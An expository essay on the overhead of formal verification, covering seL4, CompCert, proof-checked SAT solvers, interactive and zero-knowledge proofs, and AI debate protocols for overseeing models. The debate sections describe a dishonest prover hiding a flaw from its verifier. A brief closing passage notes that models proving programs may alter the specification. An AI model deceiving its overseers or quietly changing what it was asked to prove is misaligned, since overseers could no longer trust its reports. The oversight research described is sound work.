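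Verified cryptography is also fast enough for demanding users. Chakarov and colleagues note that Firefox and the Linux kernel use code from EverCrypt, a verified cryptographic library. Developers of such widely used software probably wouldn't accept a large slowdown, although adoption is weaker evidence than a direct speed comparison.

### What developers leave out

A verified program can be fast because its developers either dropped a feature that was hard to verify or kept it without a proof.

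seL4's multi-core version, for example, still has no proof. A post on the project's forum, *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels*, describes an alternative that should soon be available, which is to run a separate copy of the single-core kernel on each core. Programs will then have to handle communication between the cores themselves. This moves the difficult work out of the kernel and leaves someone else to do it.

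The guarantee can also depend on the processor. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists seven processor architectures on which seL4 ran in the years after a 2017 test flight, but the full set of proofs, down to the machine code, covered only ARMv7. The full guarantee therefore did not cover the Intel system on which Mi and colleagues measured seL4's speed.

CompCert accepts most of the C language but rejects variable-length arrays, whose size the program sets at run time. It also doesn't guarantee that two standard functions for jumping out of nested code will work. These restrictions matter little in safety-critical software, where programmers usually follow much stricter rules, but they could force someone to change an existing program before compiling it.

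Amazon's old authorization engine recorded times to the millisecond. The team building its verified replacement dropped the milliseconds to simplify the specification and proofs, reasoning that changes to access rules can take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. When they ran both engines on real requests, the missing milliseconds sometimes led to different decisions. The proof couldn't have revealed this, because the new code did exactly what the simplified specification required.

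The team also found differences in how the engines handled wildcards and unusual text characters. They needed eight trial versions before the new engine agreed with the old one on every one of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) requests. Testing and validation took about a third of the project's total effort, so the proof did not replace testing.

### Errors outside the proof

Testing compilers is an unusually direct way to measure what a proof prevents. Yang and colleagues (2011), whom CompCert's manual quotes, wrote a tool that generates random C programs. Over two and a half years of using it, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

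"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports no errors in the middle stages of CompCert, a formally verified compiler, but some in those of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested that the paper's tool, Csmith, had not caught producing incorrect code, after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that CompCert's correctness proof prevents real mistakes, although CompCert also has fewer optimizations in which to make them.

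The proof covers about 90% of CompCert's algorithms. The rest includes some early simplifications of the source code and the final steps that produce an executable file, which CompCert leaves to ordinary external tools. The theorem also applies only to programs that CompCert compiles as a whole. Developers can combine its output with libraries compiled by GCC, but they then lose the formal guarantee for the combined program.

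The guarantee also doesn't cover time or memory. CompCert's theorem concerns a program's inputs, outputs and whether it finishes, so a correctly compiled program could still run too slowly or use too much memory. Airbus had to calculate worst-case running times with a separate tool. seL4's proofs rule out many ways for one program to learn another's secrets, but they don't cover timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes.

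Programmers write and verify Amazon's authorization engine in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, but the custom compiler that translates it into Java has no proof. The team made the Java code readable so that people could review it, and part of the guarantee still depends on their being able to read it.

### Which systems people manage to verify

All these speed figures come from projects that succeeded, and most of them chose or designed their software with proof in mind. Amazon first considered verifying its existing authorization engine. But the engine used ordinary Java features that the available tools handled poorly, such as values that change as the program runs, so the team wrote a new one.

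Virtual machines show the same pattern. Verisoft XT tried and failed to verify an existing product, Hyper-V, but Amazon has since verified much of the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart in its cloud. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe it as minimalist and designed for verification from the start, yet it still needed about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the small code base made formal verification feasible. The proof covers the main operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and work continues on others, such as managing hardware devices. The rest of the software that runs the virtual machines has no such proof and has to go through the Isolation Engine to reach customers' data.

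Cryptographic code is another favourable case. Chakarov and colleagues note that people verifying a cryptographic algorithm or a compiler usually have a published standard to work from, which makes it clearer what they need to prove. Amazon's authorization team instead had to reconstruct its specification from old code and documentation.

Developers can also settle for a weaker check when a full proof would restrict them too much. For Cedar, a newer authorization system, Amazon's programmers proved properties of a specification in Lean, wrote the working program separately in Rust, and compared the two on large numbers of random inputs. This lets them use Rust freely, but the program could still differ from the specification on an untested input. Because they chose not to build a fully verified program, Cedar doesn't appear in the record as a slow or restricted one.

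Slow results can be left out of the record in the same way. The seL4 team rejected the CompCert version of its kernel, so the speed figures people quote for seL4 come from the faster version compiled with GCC. Together, these choices probably make the recorded slowdown too low for software in general. A 10–20% slowdown is a reasonable estimate for moderately optimized C code that already fits a verified compiler's restrictions. The slowdown can't be measured for a large program that relies on features nobody can yet verify, because it has no checkable version.

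## What do solvers lose when every answer must come with a proof?

Verifying a program guarantees all its answers in advance. Developers can instead leave the program unverified and check each answer separately, which is closer to prover-verifier training. The fullest record of this approach comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Since 2016, the main track of the annual SAT Competition has accepted a solver's "no" answer only if a separate program accepts its proof. For years, entrants left out techniques that the standard proof format handled badly. They have since used richer formats to bring back one of them, symmetry breaking, and a solver that uses it won the main track in 2026. Checking a proof still takes roughly as long as finding the answer.

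### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns, with each answer, evidence that a simple checker can confirm. Suppose a program must decide whether the points of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the lines join A, B, C and D in a ring, the answer is yes. The program returns a colouring, with A and C red and B and D blue, and the checker goes through the lines once to confirm that each joins a red point to a blue one.

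If we add a line from A to C, the answer becomes no, and the evidence is the loop A–B–C–A. Colours have to alternate along a loop, so if A is red, B is blue and C is red, and then A would have to be blue. The same argument applies to any loop with an odd number of lines.

Producing this evidence takes almost no extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on. If it finds a line between two points of the same colour, it traces both back to the nearest point their paths share. The two paths and the line form a loop with an odd number of lines. A bug in the program could produce bad evidence, but a correct checker would reject it, so the bug affects completeness but not soundness.

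In 1997, George Necula applied a similar idea to software from untrusted suppliers. With his proof-carrying code, the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never touching another program's memory. The recipient's computer works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler, and the program can run without repeated safety checks. But the proof usually covers only the safety rule, so a safe program can still give wrong results.

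Translation validation does something similar for compilers. A verified compiler such as CompCert has one proof that covers every program, whereas a validator compares the source and output of each compilation and tries to show that they behave the same way. The seL4 team uses its own validator to check GCC's output. Validators can fail to verify correct translations, however. Developers then have to turn off the optimization that caused the failure, improve the validator, or use unchecked code.

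### A proof that no solution exists

A SAT solver receives a formula as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several things to be true. This formula has four:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If the solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by putting them into the clauses. This formula has no solution, so the solver needs another kind of evidence. Trying all four combinations would be enough to prove that here, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations.

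Most solvers guess some values, follow the consequences until they reach a contradiction, and then add a clause that rules out the failed combination. In the usual proof format, DRAT, a proof is a log of the clauses the solver adds and deletes. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) explains that these logs are easy to write because solvers already store and manipulate clauses. They are also more compact than older kinds of proof.

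In the log below, 1 stands for x, 2 for y, and 0 marks the end of a line.

| Log line | Meaning | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | Add the clause "x" | Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, and clause 2 makes y false. |
| d 1 2 0 | Delete clause 1 | No check, because removing a requirement can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. |
| 0 | Add the empty clause | x is now true. Clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 makes y false. |

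Nothing can satisfy an empty clause, so once the checker accepts the last line, it has confirmed that the formula has no solution.

DRAT also lets a solver add some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as they can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. If "not z" never appears in the formula, the solver may add the clause "z", because any solution with z false still works with z true. The general rule uses one item in the new clause, such as "z", and every existing clause that contains its opposite. The checker merges the new clause with each of those clauses in turn, leaving out "z" and "not z", and tests each merged clause as in the first line of the table.

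The log doesn't list which clauses to use, so the checker has to search for them. A related format, LRAT, includes them with each step. For the first line of the table, it would include clauses 1 and 2, which produce the contradiction.

### The time needed to check proofs

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof now takes roughly as long as solving the problem, though LRAT proofs are much faster to check. If checking takes as long as solving, a checked "no" needs twice the computation of an unchecked one. That is a performance tax of about 100% by Leike's measure, while the tax on a "yes" is close to zero.

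The SAT Competition allows 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking the proof. If the checker runs out of time, the problem counts as unsolved even if the solver was right, which is a failure of completeness. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports 44 such timeouts in the main competition and no wrong proofs. Checkers can also run out of memory. In 2025, when the competition moved to computers with 30 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, some runs crashed while checking large proofs.

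Solvers can also check their reasoning as they go. In 2024, one version of the solver Mallob did this and came third in the parallel track, solving 345 problems to the winner's 353. An unchecked version of Mallob didn't make the top three. Checking was evidently not a serious handicap there, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Producing proofs is harder for SMT solvers because they also reason about things like arithmetic and arrays, and each kind of reasoning needs its own proof rules. To get proofs, developers often had to turn off many of a solver's more sophisticated techniques or accept proofs that skipped steps and were hard to check. The developers of cvc5, a leading SMT solver, redesigned how it records its reasoning. It can now produce detailed proofs for components no solver had covered before, and its developers describe the slowdown as acceptable.

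### Techniques that DRAT handled badly

The SAT Competition began requiring proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013, and from 2014 it accepted only DRAT. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) explains that entrants had shown no interest in the main older format, because its proofs were too complicated to produce and took too much space. DRAT suited most solvers but made two techniques difficult to use.

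Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to remove variables, is useful for parity conditions, which require a sum to be odd or even. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and x + y, y + z and x + z must all be odd. The three sums add up to 2x + 2y + 2z, which is even, but three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so there is no solution.

A parity argument can be very long when written in clauses. The condition that x + y is odd takes two clauses, "x or y" and "not x or not y". Without extra variables, a parity condition on k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses, so one on 20 variables takes 524,288. *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (2023) reports that most solvers turned off parity reasoning when they had to produce proofs. For the same reason, main-track entrants had not used it in recent years. This is direct evidence that the proof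 requirement led developers to give up a useful technique.

Symmetry breaking saves a solver from searching equivalent possibilities more than once. For example, a solver might be asked to put five pigeons into four holes, with no more than one in each. The holes are interchangeable, so the solver can assume that pigeon 1 is not in hole 1. If a solution had pigeon 1 in hole 1, swapping holes 1 and 2 would give another that fits the assumption.

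Kołodziejczyk and Thapen (2024) proved in *The strength of the dominance rule* that DRAT can handle one such symmetry. But once the solver has added a clause about pigeon 1 and hole 1, the holes are no longer interchangeable in the new formula, so the same argument may not work for the next symmetry. Researchers don't know whether DRAT can efficiently justify breaking many symmetries in general.

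According to *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022), solvers with symmetry breaking won competition tracks in 2013 and 2016, before the proof requirement kept the technique out. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, also think the need for proofs was the main obstacle. They say the time needed to find symmetries is another possible reason, but that current tools are fast enough to use by default.

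### How many problems this cost

Nobody seems to have run the same competition with and without the proof requirement, so the number of problems lost has to be estimated from tests of the missing techniques. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, ran the solver CaDiCaL on 5,344 problems from past competitions. With their form of symmetry breaking, 67 problems (1.3%) that CaDiCaL had failed to solve in 5,000 seconds took about one second.

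The table gives CaDiCaL's average running time, including the time spent on symmetry breaking. The simple method only fixes the values of individual variables, which makes its proofs short. The standard method, called lex-leader, orders equivalent solutions and adds clauses that keep only the first.

| Problems | No symmetry breaking | Simple method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions from 2002 to 2021 | 1,608 s | 1,505 s | 1,472 s |
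| 2025 competition | 1,883 s | 1,694 s | 1,594 s |
| Highly symmetric problems | 3,139 s | 1,250 s | 1,487 s |

Symmetry breaking reduced the average time by 6–15% on ordinary competition problems and by more than half on highly symmetric ones. The loss from leaving out a technique therefore depends heavily on the problems, and a small group of them can become practically impossible to solve without this being visible in the average.

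The simple method also made up for some of the missing parity reasoning. It easily solved all the Tseitin formulas, a standard family of parity problems, in the highly symmetric set. Developers who can't use one technique may find another that solves some of the same problems with shorter proofs.

A newer method has a larger effect. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) improved CaDiCaL's PAR-2 score by 22% on the 2025 problems and by 12% on the older ones. PAR-2 is the average solving time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. For a solver with a score of 2,500 seconds on 400 problems, which is close to the leaders' scores in 2025, a 22% improvement lowers the score by 550 seconds. This is equivalent to solving 22 more problems instantly, because each one removes a 10,000-second penalty and lowers the average by 25 seconds.

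These figures probably overstate what entrants lost in 2016, because the methods available then were less effective. There are no comparable figures for Gaussian elimination.

### Bringing symmetry breaking back

VeriPB is a proof format and checker that works with inequalities instead of clauses. Treating true as 1 and false as 0, "x or not y or z" becomes

x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1

Inequalities can express counting and parity arguments more directly. VeriPB also has a rule for symmetry breaking. A solver may add a condition if a specified change turns every solution that violates the condition into another solution that comes earlier in a fixed order. There are only finitely many solutions, so repeating the change must eventually lead to one that meets the condition. The changed solution only has to satisfy the original formula, so it may violate conditions added for earlier symmetries.

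Kołodziejczyk and Thapen found evidence, but not a proof, that VeriPB's system is strictly stronger than DRAT, meaning that some short VeriPB proofs have no short equivalent in DRAT. If this is true, better engineering alone could not have overcome all of DRAT's limitations.

The SAT Competition first let entrants choose the new VeriPB proof format in 2023, but this didn't immediately help symmetry-breaking solvers win. One of them, BreakID-Kissat, found answers quickly but lost credit for many of them because the checker was too slow. *The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) includes an alternative ranking that counts checker timeouts as solved. Judging by the order in which it lists the solvers, BreakID-Kissat rose from near the bottom of the official ranking to second place in the alternative one. The organisers gave BreakID-Kissat a special prize.

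The 2024 results fit this explanation. BreakID-Kissat came second on formulas that have a solution, where it needed no proofs, but the organisers list it 12th of 14 on formulas that have no solution. Symmetry breaking normally helps more with the second kind, so it is unlikely to be the reason for the low ranking. VeriPB accounted for 25 of that year's 44 checker timeouts.

Checking was slow partly because of how VeriPB wrote the order. It treated each solution as a binary number, so for three variables it compared 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ with the same sum for the changed solution. With 1,000 variables, the largest multiplier is 2⁹⁹⁹, which has 301 digits. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues replaced this sum with a series of small comparisons, using extra variables to record whether the two solutions have been equal so far.

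They tested both versions on 982 competition problems with symmetries. The results cover only the symmetry-breaking step, not the rest of the solution.

| Problems completed, out of 982 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry breaker wrote a proof | 930 | 982 |
| VeriPB checked it | 806 | 893 |
| Formally verified checker also accepted it | 732 | 799 |

Writing the proof now slows symmetry breaking by at most a small constant factor. Checking the proof is often many orders of magnitude faster than before, but it still did not finish for 9% of the problems.

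Other researchers looked for symmetry-breaking methods with simpler proofs. The method in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* writes its proofs in a format that extends DRAT by letting the solver specify a swap, such as exchanging holes 1 and 2. An ordinary checker took an average of 16 seconds to check the method's symmetry proofs on the 2025 problems. It saved less solving time than the standard method, an average of 189 seconds on those problems compared with 289. The method in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* later substantially outperformed both, and its proofs are still compact.

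Symmetry breaking was just as valid when the competition accepted only DRAT proofs. Its return is therefore good evidence that the proof language caused part of the loss, and that better languages and methods designed around them can reduce it.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025, the symmetry-breaking solver Satsuma-Kissat ranked next to last in the organisers' list for formulas without a solution. A year later, a newer version won the main track overall, solving 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the research group behind Mallob. Main-track entrants still had to supply proofs, as the SAT Competition's *Output Format* sets out, but could now choose among several formats.

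Parity reasoning has made less of a comeback. Beame and Sun describe an experimental solver, Xorcle, in the proceedings of the *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing* (2026). Xorcle writes proofs in a format that includes parity conditions. It outperformed leading solvers on a selection of problems stated in that form, which is a much narrower test than a general competition.

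Proofs can still handicap the fastest solvers. Mallob won the 2026 parallel track, where proofs are optional, with a version designed purely for performance. That version uses symmetry breaking, Gaussian elimination and the solver Kissat (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026, *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*). Mallob's developers also entered a version that checks its proofs as it runs, and it performed significantly worse. It needed a detailed log, so it had to use CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, and at least some of the gap probably comes from that change rather than the time spent checking.

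## Does complexity theory set a minimum cost?

Complexity theory doesn't set a high minimum for the work needed to prove the result of a precisely defined computation. In the best protocols, an honest prover does only a small multiple of the original work, and a much weaker verifier can check the result. Practical systems are far less efficient, and general-purpose ones multiply the work by ten thousand to a million. When the right answer depends on human judgement, the guarantees need extra assumptions, and a single prover can't always convince a verifier that asks only a few questions.

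### Checking a problem without solving it

The problem that SAT solvers work on belongs to a class called NP. A solution may be hard to find, but every "yes" answer has short evidence that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking this evidence to reading a proof in a book, where the reader can't ask questions.

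Proving a "no" answer may take a very long proof, as in SAT solvers' logs, but random questions can sometimes replace it. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points are different, not just relabelled copies of each other. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are copies, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

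*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a verifier who follows this protocol learns only that the claim is true. Theorists call such exchanges interactive proofs. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, covers problems that may take exponential time to solve.

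Verifiers can also save work by reading only part of a proof. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem shows that a prover can rewrite the evidence for any NP problem so that a verifier who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of catching an error. Repeating the check makes an undetected error less likely. The rewritten proof is longer, but in the best constructions the extra factor grows very slowly. In 2024, Noga Ron-Zewi and Ron Rothblum proved that, for a large class of problems, the proof needs to be only slightly longer than the ordinary evidence if the verifier can also ask the prover questions.

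### A small example

Many interactive proofs use the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms without adding them up. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle.

Take the formula "(x or y) and z". With true as 1 and false as 0, the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding g over all eight combinations counts the solutions, and the prover claims that there are 3. If the total were 0, the same protocol would prove that the formula has no solution.

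1. The prover adds up g over y and z but leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 + 2 = 3, and sees that this matches the claim. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and works out 5 + 1 = 6.
2. The prover fixes x at 5, adds up g over z, and sends 5 − 4y. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as required. The verifier picks 3 for y and gets −7.
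3. The prover fixes y at 3 and sends −7z. The values at 0 and 1 add up to −7. The verifier picks 2 for z and gets −14.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 3, 2) itself. It is also −14, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 4 solutions. It would have to begin with a false expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the verifier's random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where the false and true expressions agree. If it lands anywhere else, the prover has another false claim to defend in the next round. Over three rounds, the verifier misses the false claim at most about 3% of the time, and drawing the random numbers from a wider range makes that chance negligible.

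The prover can work from a table of g's values. Each time the verifier picks a number, the prover combines the entries in pairs, which halves the table.

| Work | 3 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of g to find the total without a proof | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| Prover's extra table updates | 6 | 1,048,574 |
| Prover's extra additions | 2 | 1,048,536 |
| Verifier's rounds, each with one addition and one random test | 3 | 20 |
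| Verifier's evaluations of g | 1 | 1 |

The prover does about one extra update and one extra addition for each evaluation, however many variables there are. Formulas that repeat a variable need longer messages and more work.

But the table compares the prover with someone who tries every combination, which is the slowest way to solve the problem. The proof adds little work relative to that, but this isn't much use to someone with a better method. A good SAT solver might settle a formula with 100 variables in a second, while this prover would need a table with about 10³⁰ entries. *iSMC* (2026) describes a verification tool that combines interactive proofs with compact diagrams of logical formulas, which can avoid writing out a full table.

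### Proving work that the prover has already done

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a way to prove the result of a particular computation, so the prover can start from an efficient method. They treat the computation as layers of simple operations. The prover uses sum-check to turn a claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before it, and repeats this until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

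Theorists call this a doubly efficient proof because the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the prover in the 2008 protocol and a 2013 refinement takes longer than the original computation by a logarithmic or constant factor. Ignoring constants, a logarithmic factor is about 20 for a million operations, while a constant factor doesn't grow with the computation.

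The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers in the computation. It therefore saves a great deal of work when a million operations are arranged in 100 layers, but none if each operation depends on the one before. Later protocols extend the saving to long computations that use little memory.

These protocols prove only that a program ran correctly. Applied to a language model, they could prove that a company used the model it advertised to answer a customer's question. If the model wrongly answered that Shawna's father is 75, the proof would still be valid. To prove that an answer is correct, someone has to define what makes it correct.

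### Cryptographic proofs in practice

Developers can already prove that ordinary programs ran correctly by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. It runs the program, records every step and produces a short proof that anyone can check. These proofs use cryptography to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier, and they are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

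Checking a proof usually takes little computation, so a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance* treats the prover's work as the main limit on where such proofs are useful. In *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, from March 2025, Justin Thaler, a researcher at the same investment firm, estimated that proving a program's result took nearly a million times as much computation as running it. That figure had not improved in the previous year. Thaler expected a few systems to get below 100,000 times by the end of 2025 and below 10,000 within two years.

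More recently, Ron Rothblum, writing for the zkVM company Succinct, gave a range of 10,000 to a million. That range comes from Thaler, so it isn't independent evidence that general programs have become less work to prove. The evidence of progress is better for narrower tasks. Rothblum and two colleagues built Flock, which proves large batches of standard hash computations (hashes are short fingerprints of data). Flock takes about 170 times as long as computing the hashes for one common function and 245 times for another. On the first, it is about 8.4 times as fast as the previous best system, which must therefore have taken about 1,400 times as long as the computation.

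In Leike's terms, Flock's tax is about 17,000–25,000%, and a zkVM that multiplies the work by 10,000 has a tax of about a million per cent. Flock is still a research prototype, and the trade-off for its speed is that it can't prove arbitrary programs. It builds on theoretical work showing that repeated computations can be proved almost as fast as they run, so the remaining overhead doesn't appear to be a fundamental minimum.

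*Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos et al., 2025) tested 58 programs on two zkVMs. Programs that normally finish in milliseconds took seconds to hours to run and prove, because the proof has to cover every instruction. Optimizations that speed up programs on ordinary processors can therefore slow down proving. Replacing a division with several simpler operations made one program 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor, but its proof took 40% longer on one of the zkVMs. Standard compiler optimization cut proving time by a little over half on average, which is small compared with a 10,000-fold overhead.

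Neural networks are a poor fit for these machines. They usually do huge numbers of floating-point calculations in parallel, while the zkVMs have to emulate floating-point arithmetic with other instructions and can't run instructions in parallel. Even if a proof took only 10,000 times as much computation as the original, an answer that took one second to compute would take almost three hours to prove on the same hardware. A prover designed for neural networks could probably avoid some of this overhead, as Flock does for hashing.

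Thaler also warns that zkVMs have many bugs and that fixing some of them may make proofs slower. Formally verifying the verifier's code would be enough to protect soundness, and that code is less than a tenth as complex as the prover's.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A model can also learn to write a proof for a fixed verifier. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 21, the answer is 3, and a proof consists of the numbers −2 and 3:

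30 × (−2) + 21 × 3 = 3

The verifier checks that 3 divides both 30 and 21, and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 3 and can't be larger than 3. The check therefore rejects every wrong answer, however capable the prover is.

The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid proofs |
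|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

By the definition used here, the legibility tax in the last row is 1.2 percentage points. But a user who accepts only proved answers would get 3.8 points fewer correct answers than with the answers-only model. The intermediate steps helped the model write valid proofs without making its answers more accurate. This fits the suggestion that Kirchner and colleagues' prover would have lost less accuracy with scratch paper.

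This low tax depends on an exact definition of the right answer and a handwritten verifier proven to be sound. Arithmetic has both, but most of what people ask language models doesn't.

Neural interactive proofs replace the handwritten verifier with a trained one. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if a problem has a valid proof system, the solutions of their training game are exactly the valid proof systems, up to a margin of error. Their result is close to Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 but allows many rounds of questions. When the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier runs in polynomial time, a single message from the prover is enough for problems in NP, and many rounds are enough for all of PSPACE.

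The theorem assumes that training minimizes the verifier's worst error on any input, whereas ordinary training reduces its average error on a set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day estimated worst-case performance by running each test problem 10 times and counting the problems the verifier got wrong every time. Most of their protocols did better on this measure than a verifier trained alone, but a finite set of tests cannot establish the guarantee for every input.

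### When the right answer depends on human judgement

The classical results assume that the verifier knows exactly what it is checking and never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that human reviewers do. More fundamentally, theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can both fail when a computation depends on an oracle.

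Suppose an answer depends on 10,000 human judgements, and changing any one of them would change the answer. A verifier who checks only a few could easily miss a wrong one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a proof that no interactive protocol with a single prover can handle all such tasks efficiently.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the answer stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. In one of their protocols, the prover commits to all its predictions of human judgement using a cryptographic fingerprint, then proves that the answer follows from them. The verifier checks a random sample of the predictions by asking people. If more than 1% of the predictions are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding an error, whether there are ten thousand predictions or ten million.

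Both papers use the example of a long legal contract, which may not meet this assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Asking several people about each passage makes each judgement more reliable, but it doesn't make the contract less sensitive to a single bad clause.

In a debate, a second AI model looks for errors in the first model's argument. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, the first model writes out its whole argument, the second disputes one step, and the verifier checks only that step. For an argument with T steps, the honest model's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with T. The protocol requires that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and that the models can predict human judgement accurately.

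A fixed number of questions can still be very large. When people's answers vary, the protocol collects enough of them to estimate what share of people would agree with the disputed step. It also requires a limit, K, on how much small changes in those shares can affect the final result. By the printed formula, settling one step with K = 1 takes about 20 million human answers. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, and a version checked in Lean uses different ones, but the theorem alone doesn't show that debate is practical.

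### Arguments with hidden flaws

Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work, so the debaters could instead split a claim into parts and argue about only one of them. But a dishonest prover can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It splits the claim into ten parts, each stating that the number has no factors in a certain range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows that at least one part is false, but it can't tell which without finding a factor, and that could take far too long.

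In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part where it predicts the estimate is wrong, and earns more the further off the estimate is. If one of the ten parts is false and neither side can identify it, the opponent can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 points, so hiding the flaw earns it little.

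This protocol can reject correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if it knows the answer to every part and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the conclusion only slightly. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two-thirds of them do. A mathematical proof is much less stable, because one false step can ruin it. The researchers deliberately let the protocol reject unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. An AI system trained this way might therefore have to give up correct answers that it can justify only with an unstable argument, which would be a legibility tax.

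Computation also rises steeply with the number of parts at each split, q, because the formula includes the factor q × 2^(3q). This factor is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had used the wrong definition of stability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried training language models with this protocol. The models debated questions about long reading passages, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The prover often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, which made the judge's feedback less useful for training.

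Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the game's incentives and what ordinary training can learn, not just on scale. Their experiments can't rule out scale as the sole cause, because the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and the largest trained for just 120 rounds. The debates were also short and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested.

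## Have language models made proofs cheap?

Language models have made it much cheaper to prove that a small program meets a given specification. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved about a thousand competitive-programming solutions correct, at a typical cost of $1.20 per proof. But verified software probably still takes more work than ordinary software. People have to write the specification and check that the model hasn't changed it, and models often fail on larger programs. Models also sometimes write slower code because it is easier to prove correct.

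### Theorems from the seL4 proof

Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years, and researchers now test language models on theorems from that proof. In the best early result, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 51.67% on a different set of 660.

Their model, AutoReal-Prover, has only 7 billion parameters, so a company can run it on its own computers. The researchers split existing seL4 proofs into about 200,000 steps and had a language model explain how each step changed what was left to prove. They trained AutoReal-Prover on these explanations, leaving out the theorems they planned to test it on. The model then wrote each proof in one go, and Isabelle checked it.

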